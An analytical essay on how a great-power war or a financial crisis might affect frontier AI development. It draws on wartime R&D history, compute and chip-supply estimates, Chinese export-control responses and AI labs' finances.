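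Fernald and colleagues call the United States the productivity frontier because its market economy has the highest overall TFP. This is different from the technological frontier. Their evidence shows that the average American business improved slowly after the mid-2000s, but a few laboratories and companies could still have been advancing the technological frontier.

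## Would a great-power war speed up or slow down frontier AI development?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models of their time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them, and the main physical input is compute, the processing power of the chips that train, test and run the models. A war between the United States and China could speed up this work if both governments funded a race, as the American government funded radar and the atomic bomb. It could also slow the work down by cutting off the supply of chips.

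### The conditions of 1940–45

The hope that a war would speed up AI rests mainly on the record of OSRD, the agency that contracted out American war research. OSRD worked under favourable conditions, and AI in late 2026 meets them only in part:

- Safe laboratories: No enemy could bomb MIT. American AI laboratories are also far from any likely battlefield, though hackers can reach them. Most of their chips, however, come from Taiwan, within easy range of Chinese missiles.
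- Idle capacity: In 1940 the United States still had many unemployed workers and idle factories. AI companies in 2026 are already competing for chips, power and engineers, so a government that wanted more of these would mostly have to take them from somebody else.
- Unused science: Scientists had discovered fission and penicillin before OSRD existed. James Conant, one of its leaders, wrote that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". AI companies often put new methods into products within months, so fewer are waiting for a sponsor. Armed forces have probably used them less, and a war could change that quickly.
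- Little earlier public money: OSRD started from almost nothing, whereas investors already pay for AI on an enormous scale.
- A clear military user: Officers helped OSRD choose its projects and followed them through to mass production. Armed forces today want AI for intelligence, drones and cyberattacks, but companies train general models mainly for civilian customers. Gross and Sampat doubt that the wartime model fits climate research as well as it fitted weapons, partly because private firms are the main customers there too.

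### How much could a government add?

OSRD spent $536 million in total, or over $9 billion in 2022 prices. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026 alone, about 80 times as much, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

These figures measure different things. OSRD paid for research and prototypes, while the armed forces paid for mass production and, from 1943, for the atomic bomb. The companies' $725 billion covers buildings, chips and power equipment around the world. It excludes most researchers' pay but includes Amazon's warehouses and many machines that will serve customers rather than do research.

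Shares of national output give a fairer comparison. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and the Apollo programme at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. The four companies' plans equal about 2.4 per cent of GDP. If only a third of that money went on AI, the AI spending would still match Apollo's peak.

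OSRD also raised spending from a very low base. According to Gross and Sampat, it spent ten to a hundred times as much as the whole federal government had previously invested in research. Companies and foundations had been paying for research too, so the national total rose by much less. But even a tenfold rise from $725 billion would cost over $7 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of American GDP. A government would therefore find less unfunded AI work to support than OSRD found in physics and medicine. The remaining work would probably be the kind that mostly benefits others, such as basic research that companies have little reason to publish.

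Some people want a state-run project anyway. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Berg and Ho estimated how large a model such a project could train if it spent as much as Apollo for three years:

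0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The 3.99 represents three years of purchases, with chips improving by 30 per cent a year. Each dollar buys 22 billion arithmetic operations a second, a simpler number format doubles the speed, and the chips do useful work 40 per cent of the time over 100 days. A separate estimate from Nvidia's expected sales gave about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho concluded that the project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. They thought this would be about two years ahead of the trend.

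The four companies now plan to invest three times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed, which weakens the case for public money. But Berg and Ho think that combining the country's AI chips, now divided among several companies, would bring larger models forward by about a year even without new money. A single project with all the chips would have four to five times as much compute as the largest private project.

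This gain comes only once, because afterwards the project can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Developers also have to make smaller test runs before a very large one, and these take time however many chips they have. Pooling everything would also abandon one of OSRD's best methods, funding several approaches at once.

### Chips from a few factories

TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and two of the three main makers of the memory those chips need are South Korean. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) rates these companies' factories as critical to AI, and a war over Taiwan could destroy or isolate many of them.

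*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a blog post whose author calls it mostly speculation, cites two estimates of the damage. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, the world's output of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps fifteen years. These estimates are too far apart to show whether a war would delay AI developers by two years or ten.

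The history suggests that losing Taiwan would slow AI down for years. During the Second World War, American industry took about three years to replace most natural rubber with synthetic rubber, even though it already knew the chemistry. Chip makers outside Taiwan also know the basic chemistry of their product, but the most advanced factories need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and TSMC's engineers hold much of its expertise. The United States would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and Intel's own plants. Heavy orders might make them more efficient, as they did for the busiest wartime aircraft plants, but the aircraft plants could still get their tools and materials.

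### Power, data centres and money

Electricity is a smaller problem for the United States. Berg and Ho calculated that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, while companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, much as the Manhattan Project got priority for scarce materials. But wartime priorities took equipment from American shops and railways in the 1940s, and households and other industries would probably go short in the same way if the government put AI first.

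The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, disrupted energy supplies but spared the chip factories. The near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip makers use for cooling. Natural gas prices rose by about 70 per cent in Europe and Asia but hardly moved in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses.

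In April Epoch AI expected little damage to AI chip production, because chip makers could outbid other buyers. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour cost under $3 billion, less than 3 per cent of its revenue. TSMC could easily absorb even a doubling of its power bill. The greater risk was that higher power prices would lead companies to cancel some planned data centres in Europe and Asia.

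Data centres near the fighting did much worse. Amazon confirmed that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. The United States and Israel also attacked data centres in Tehran, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*.

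More than six months later, most of the affected services at Amazon's Abu Dhabi and Bahrain sites were still down, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. OpenAI had not yet signed a lease at a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi. Each gigawatt of AI data centre costs at least $50 billion, so companies have good reason to build elsewhere.

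This fits the historical record, in which countries with fighting on their own soil suffer most. It provides little evidence about a war between the United States and China, because Iran could not easily reach Taiwan, South Korea or the American mainland. China could attack Taiwan and South Korea, and cyberattacks could disrupt data centres anywhere.

Private money would probably become scarcer too. Federle and colleagues found that share prices fall markedly after a war begins, even in countries that take no part, and that long-term interest rates rise a little. A country whose imports from the war zone equalled 3 per cent of its GDP before the war loses about 2 per cent of its output. The United States buys a great deal from both China and Taiwan. However, countries fighting abroad did not lose output on average, probably because military spending made up for the lost trade. Governments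 might therefore replace some of the private money for AI, and would then choose more of the projects.

### Researchers

Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, including many in China. If the government expelled them or barred them from a secret project, it would lose experience it could not quickly replace. German universities recovered from the bombing of their buildings but not from the dismissal of their scientists. If the United States let these researchers stay and also took in others fleeing the war, it might gain, as it did from the refugee chemists of the 1930s.

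A draft should do less harm, as long as officials exempt AI researchers. OSRD had an office that helped its staff and contractors avoid conscription. A war's effect on the supply of AI researchers therefore depends more on immigration and security policy than on the fighting.

### What Chinese developers did without the best chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. These export controls are the closest present-day test of whether a shortage leads AI developers to invent useful things.

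Chinese companies did develop substitutes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips rather than Nvidia's. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that the company's chips now outsell Nvidia's in China.

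But Huawei's chips remain less powerful than the best imported ones, as Xu admitted, and the company can't make enough of them even for Chinese customers. Its supplier SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. Huawei's next chips, the Ascend 960 series, will not go on sale until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chinese officials also encouraged companies to switch to domestic chips, even after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell some better ones, so the shortage of imported chips alone does not explain Huawei's growth.

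Huawei is mostly catching up with methods that others already have, as French cotton mills did behind the Napoleonic blockade. This helps China become more self-reliant but doesn't advance the technological frontier.

The controls may have changed the direction of innovation more clearly in software. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after 2022 Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They also found that, around major American policy decisions, weekly forks (copies that programmers make of shared software to change it) of language-model software rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese projects and 0.012 among American ones, a difference-in-differences estimate of 0.131.

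Jin and colleagues claim only that these changes were correlated with the controls. China had officially promoted open-source software since 2015, and a wave of interest in Chinese models could have produced the same pattern. A shift in emphasis also doesn't show that Chinese researchers invented more in total.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to the research papers they probably came from, and found that Chinese invention increasingly relied on Chinese science. This trend is not specific to AI, and some of it would probably have happened without the chip controls.

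*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites writers on both sides of the debate. An article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because engineers had to learn to use limited compute more efficiently. A study for another Washington group, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. The Brookings claim is hard to believe in its strong form, because engineers with plenty of chips can also use efficient methods and train larger models with them.

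The controls were also much milder than a war would be. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. A wartime blockade would probably stop such sales entirely. China's experience is good evidence that developers short of chips keep making progress, but it probably understates how much a war would slow them down.

### Which AI work would gain, and who could read it

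A war would probably help AI that armed forces could use within a year or two, such as software for drones, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks. OSRD also chose projects that could be used that soon. Efficient models that run on cheap chips would also benefit, because armies need them in the field and because compute would be scarce.

Consumer products would lose out, as American television did in 1942, and so would research that might be useful only after the war. *Taiwan war timelines* also expects little room for safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. That would be a serious loss if governments were rushing powerful systems into use, but it would not show up in measures of AI progress. The change in direction could also outlast the war, since the American lead in electronics was still growing two decades after OSRD closed.

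Secrecy would probably slow AI down in the long run, as the loss of foreign research slowed scientists in the First World War and secrecy orders in the Second held back later inventions. Leading American AI companies already keep many of their methods to themselves, so secrecy would hinder them less than it hindered physicists in 1940. It would do more harm to openly shared work. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers now use openly released Chinese models at similar rates, and a war would probably end much of this sharing.

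Trade restrictions already seem to have reduced Chinese patenting in the United States. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that Chinese applications there fell by 9 to 40 per cent compared with Chinese applications to the European and international patent offices. But a company that can't sell a product in America has little reason to patent it there, so the fall doesn't mean that Chinese firms invented that much less.

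Supporters of secrecy care more about keeping ahead of a rival than about total progress. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that frontier AI could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage, and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is true, an open laboratory speeds up AI development in both countries, and more secrecy could widen the American lead even while slowing American research.

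### A state-funded race or a lost supply chain

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that around 2026 or 2027 American officials will see AI as a decisive military technology and start asking for an AGI version of the Manhattan Project. His argument is strongest where it does not depend on money. A government at war can do things that no company can, such as pooling every chip in the country, overriding planning delays and protecting laboratories from spies. It can also move fast. During the Second World War, OSRD could review a project within a week, and its contractors usually started work before signing anything.

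*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds Aschenbrenner's premises about AI plausible but denies that they must lead to a government takeover. The history of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) supports this objection, since the agency left most scientists in their own universities and companies. Several firms still refused its first contracts, which let the government decide who would own their inventions, so OSRD had to offer them the first right to patent. AI companies would bargain just as hard over control of a model worth far more than most wartime patents.

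A great-power war could slow frontier AI by disrupting the supply of new chips, which it needs every year. TSMC's factories are harder to copy than the cavity magnetron, which American firms could make themselves once Britain had shared it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) expects rapid growth in AI to continue until 2030, and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why it might not. China also gets many of its best chips from Taiwan, so a war could hold back both sides, and it's unclear which would end up ahead.

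An example with invented numbers shows how both arguments can be right for a while. Suppose American companies own 100 units of compute, and the largest laboratory has a quarter of it. In peacetime they would buy 100 more units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. A war cuts these purchases by 90 per cent, and the government puts all the remaining compute into one project.

| End of year | Largest laboratory in peacetime | Single wartime project | Whole country in peacetime |
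|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 110 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 130 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 170 | 800 |

The wartime project stays ahead of the best peacetime laboratory for two years and then falls behind. By the end of the third year, the country has about a fifth of the compute it would have had without the war. If the war left the chip factories alone, the project would have 800 units of compute by then, four times as much as the largest peacetime laboratory. Where the fighting takes place therefore matters more than how much the government spends.

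The example favours the wartime project by assuming that no data centre comes under attack and that the government takes chips from every hospital, bank and shop that uses AI. But it leaves out the better methods that developers short of chips would probably find to use less compute, as Chinese developers seem to have done, which would recover part of the loss.

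## Would a financial crisis slow down frontier AI development?

A war could stop AI developers from getting new chips. A financial crisis would leave the chip factories running, but some of the companies that buy or rent the chips might run out of money, and the effect on frontier AI would depend largely on which ones did.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft are the biggest investors in data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counted over $210 billion of investment by the four companies between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

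Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft used to pay for their AI investments mostly out of their earnings, but the first three no longer can. Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* show that those three together had $36.4 billion left over after their investments in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. All four make large profits and can borrow to cover a gap, and have done so. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis, puts new AI-related debt in 2026 at more than $500 billion, of which the largest cloud companies raised $279 billion.

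OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to pay for their research. They also own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI expects to spend more than it takes in, by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It also expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion. Investors must cover the shortfall, and OpenAI has had trouble closing a $20 billion funding round. It has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

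Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. In November it raised more than $100 billion by listing its shares. But it has promised to spend $895.4 billion on compute over the coming years. About $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

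### Which developers would have to cut back

Aghion and colleagues found in French data that firms short of credit cut their research sharply in slumps, while other firms did not need to. By late 2026, bond investors were already making a similar distinction among AI companies. Over three months, the extra interest they demanded over very safe bonds rose by a median of 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It rose by 1.78 points for Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and by 5.57 points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5 per cent.

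Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are therefore less exposed to a financial crisis, because their parent companies have large profits and can still borrow cheaply. They might cut back anyway. Barlevy found that research growth dipped in recessions even at companies with plenty of cash, and Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent after it reported its third-quarter results.

OpenAI is relatively exposed to a financial crisis, though not immediately. According to Fakti's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), it had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to cover its planned shortfalls for about two years. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX, also looks exposed, because SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 and probably can't do that without a lot of outside money. SpaceX rents some of its chips to Anthropic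 and Google, but NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that these customers can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

Anthropic's cash would partly protect it from a financial crisis, but its share-sale documents list the risk that its partners will be unable to raise money for the chips they have promised it. A laboratory that can pay for compute could still lose it if its supplier cannot borrow. Similarly, in German counties that depended on Commerzbank, even firms that used other banks did worse.

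### The dot-com crash

The closest precedent is the collapse of internet and telecommunications shares after March 2000. The Nasdaq index, which includes many American technology companies, had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002.

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied how American high-tech firms paid for research during the 1990s boom. Young firms did more research when they had more cash coming in or sold more shares, but mature firms' research did not depend on either. This difference suggests that finance mattered, because better industry prospects, which could also have raised both share sales and research, should have encouraged mature firms too. They concluded that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the decade's boom in research. If so, young firms' research was bound to fall when investors stopped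 buying their shares.

The infrastructure built during the dot-com boom survived the crash. Telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and most of it was unused when they failed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 owing about $12 billion, and the next year a Singaporean company bought a controlling stake for $250 million. Internet companies later got cheap capacity for services such as online video, which few people had wanted in 1999. American productivity also kept growing quickly until about 2005, so the crash did not stop other firms from using the technology.

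A similar sale of AI data centres could help the surviving developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that the leading laboratories can for now increase their compute faster than the world's total grows, because other companies use so much of it. In a crash, a laboratory with cash could take over chips that weaker companies had given up.

The parallel fails mainly because chips lose value much faster than cable. Fibre laid in 1999 can still carry traffic, and engineers can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar would buy about five times as much after four years. Chips left idle for three or four years by a crisis would therefore not be the bargain that old fibre was. The buildings and power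 connections would keep more of their value, since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

So far, a shortage of chips has hidden much of this loss. Nvidia told investors that customers renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but independent price records also show rents rising for newer chips. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that renting Nvidia's B300 chip cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026.

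The price then fell to $7.19 within a month. Multi-year rents for some advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks, according to a report relayed in 凤凰网's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). It attributes the fall to new American export rules, which left more chips for sale in the United States, as well as more expensive credit and delays in building data centres. Elon Musk, whose company rents out chips, said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Falling rents help laboratories looking for more compute, but they hurt companies like CoreWeave, which borrow against their chips and could find their next loan harder to get.

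### What a one-year freeze in compute would cost

A rough calculation shows how much a crisis might delay frontier AI. Developers improve models by using more compute for training and by finding algorithms that produce a more capable model from the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. If we assume that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, then effective compute, which combines the two, grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 each year.

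If a crisis held training compute at the same level for a year, effective compute would grow only 3 times instead of 15. These increases multiply, so logarithms are needed to convert them into time:

progress lost = ln 5 ÷ ln 15 = 1.61 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 0.6 years, or about 7 months

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and a developer short of money might lay off some researchers. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to twofold, the loss would be 1 − ln 2 ÷ ln 15 of a year, or about 9 months. The table also shows a milder case, in which developers spend as much on training as the year before but get about 50 per cent more compute because chips have improved.

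| Training compute during the year | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | None |
| Grows 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | About 5 months |
| Frozen | 3 times | 3 times | About 7 months |
| Frozen | 2 times | 2 times | About 9 months |
| Frozen | None | No growth | 12 months |

The calculation assumes that equal multiples of effective compute bring equal progress, and that growth returns to its old rate after the one-year freeze without making up the lost ground. The delay would be temporary if developers caught up afterwards, and longer if the freeze lasted several years or compute fell.

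The growth rate of compute is better established than that of algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives fivefold annual growth for compute, but twofold to sixfold for algorithms. At those rates, a freeze would delay progress by 6 to 8 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, based on the fall in what users pay after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

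Some newer estimates are much higher. The median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about 10× a year, which would cut the loss to 5 months. But individual estimates range from 2× to 400×, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. Matching an existing level is probably easier than reaching a new one, so this estimate is weaker evidence about progress at the frontier.

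Other research suggests that the loss could be greater than 7 months. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as models use more compute, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from larger training runs.

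*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which need compute. If compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete eventually grows half as fast. A permanent freeze in compute would therefore end progress, but a one-year freeze would delay it by less than a year, because algorithms would keep improving for a while with the compute already available. The model assumes that researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for missing compute by having better ideas. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on only two families of AI models and don't consider the results decisive.

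The peacetime trend may not last either. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5 times a year, half as fast as training compute. Once the leading laboratories take over most of the compute that others now use, growth in their compute will depend more on chip production. If training compute would have grown only 2.5 times a year without a crisis, a one-year freeze would set progress back by about 5 months at that slower pace.

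### Faster adoption or less research?

A crisis could slow AI labs' development of new models while speeding up the use of existing ones. Hershbein and Kahn's study of job advertisements suggests that the Great Recession led American employers to replace routine work sooner. But Anzoategui and colleagues argue that firms adopt new methods more slowly when demand is weak.

AI may suit a cost-cutting firm better than earlier technologies did. A factory needs a loan or savings to buy a machine, but an office can pay for AI by the amount it uses. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the price had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. Firms would still have to reorganise their work and check the results, which takes staff time that a struggling firm may not have.

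The case that a crisis would reduce research funding is stronger, at least for developers that depend on outside money. Suppose OpenAI's customers cut their budgets and its 2027 revenue is $70 billion instead of $105 billion. If its costs stayed the same, its shortfall would rise from $40 billion to $75 billion and use up most of its cash in a year. In practice it would cut costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and research is easier to cut because serving customers brings in money immediately. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that companies with debts to refinance in 2008 made a similar choice, cutting basic and applied research but largely sparing product development.

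Wider use of AI could bring AI labs enough revenue to protect their research. But firms that want to save money have good reason to choose a cheap model over the newest one, so even rapid adoption might do little to fund the next frontier model.
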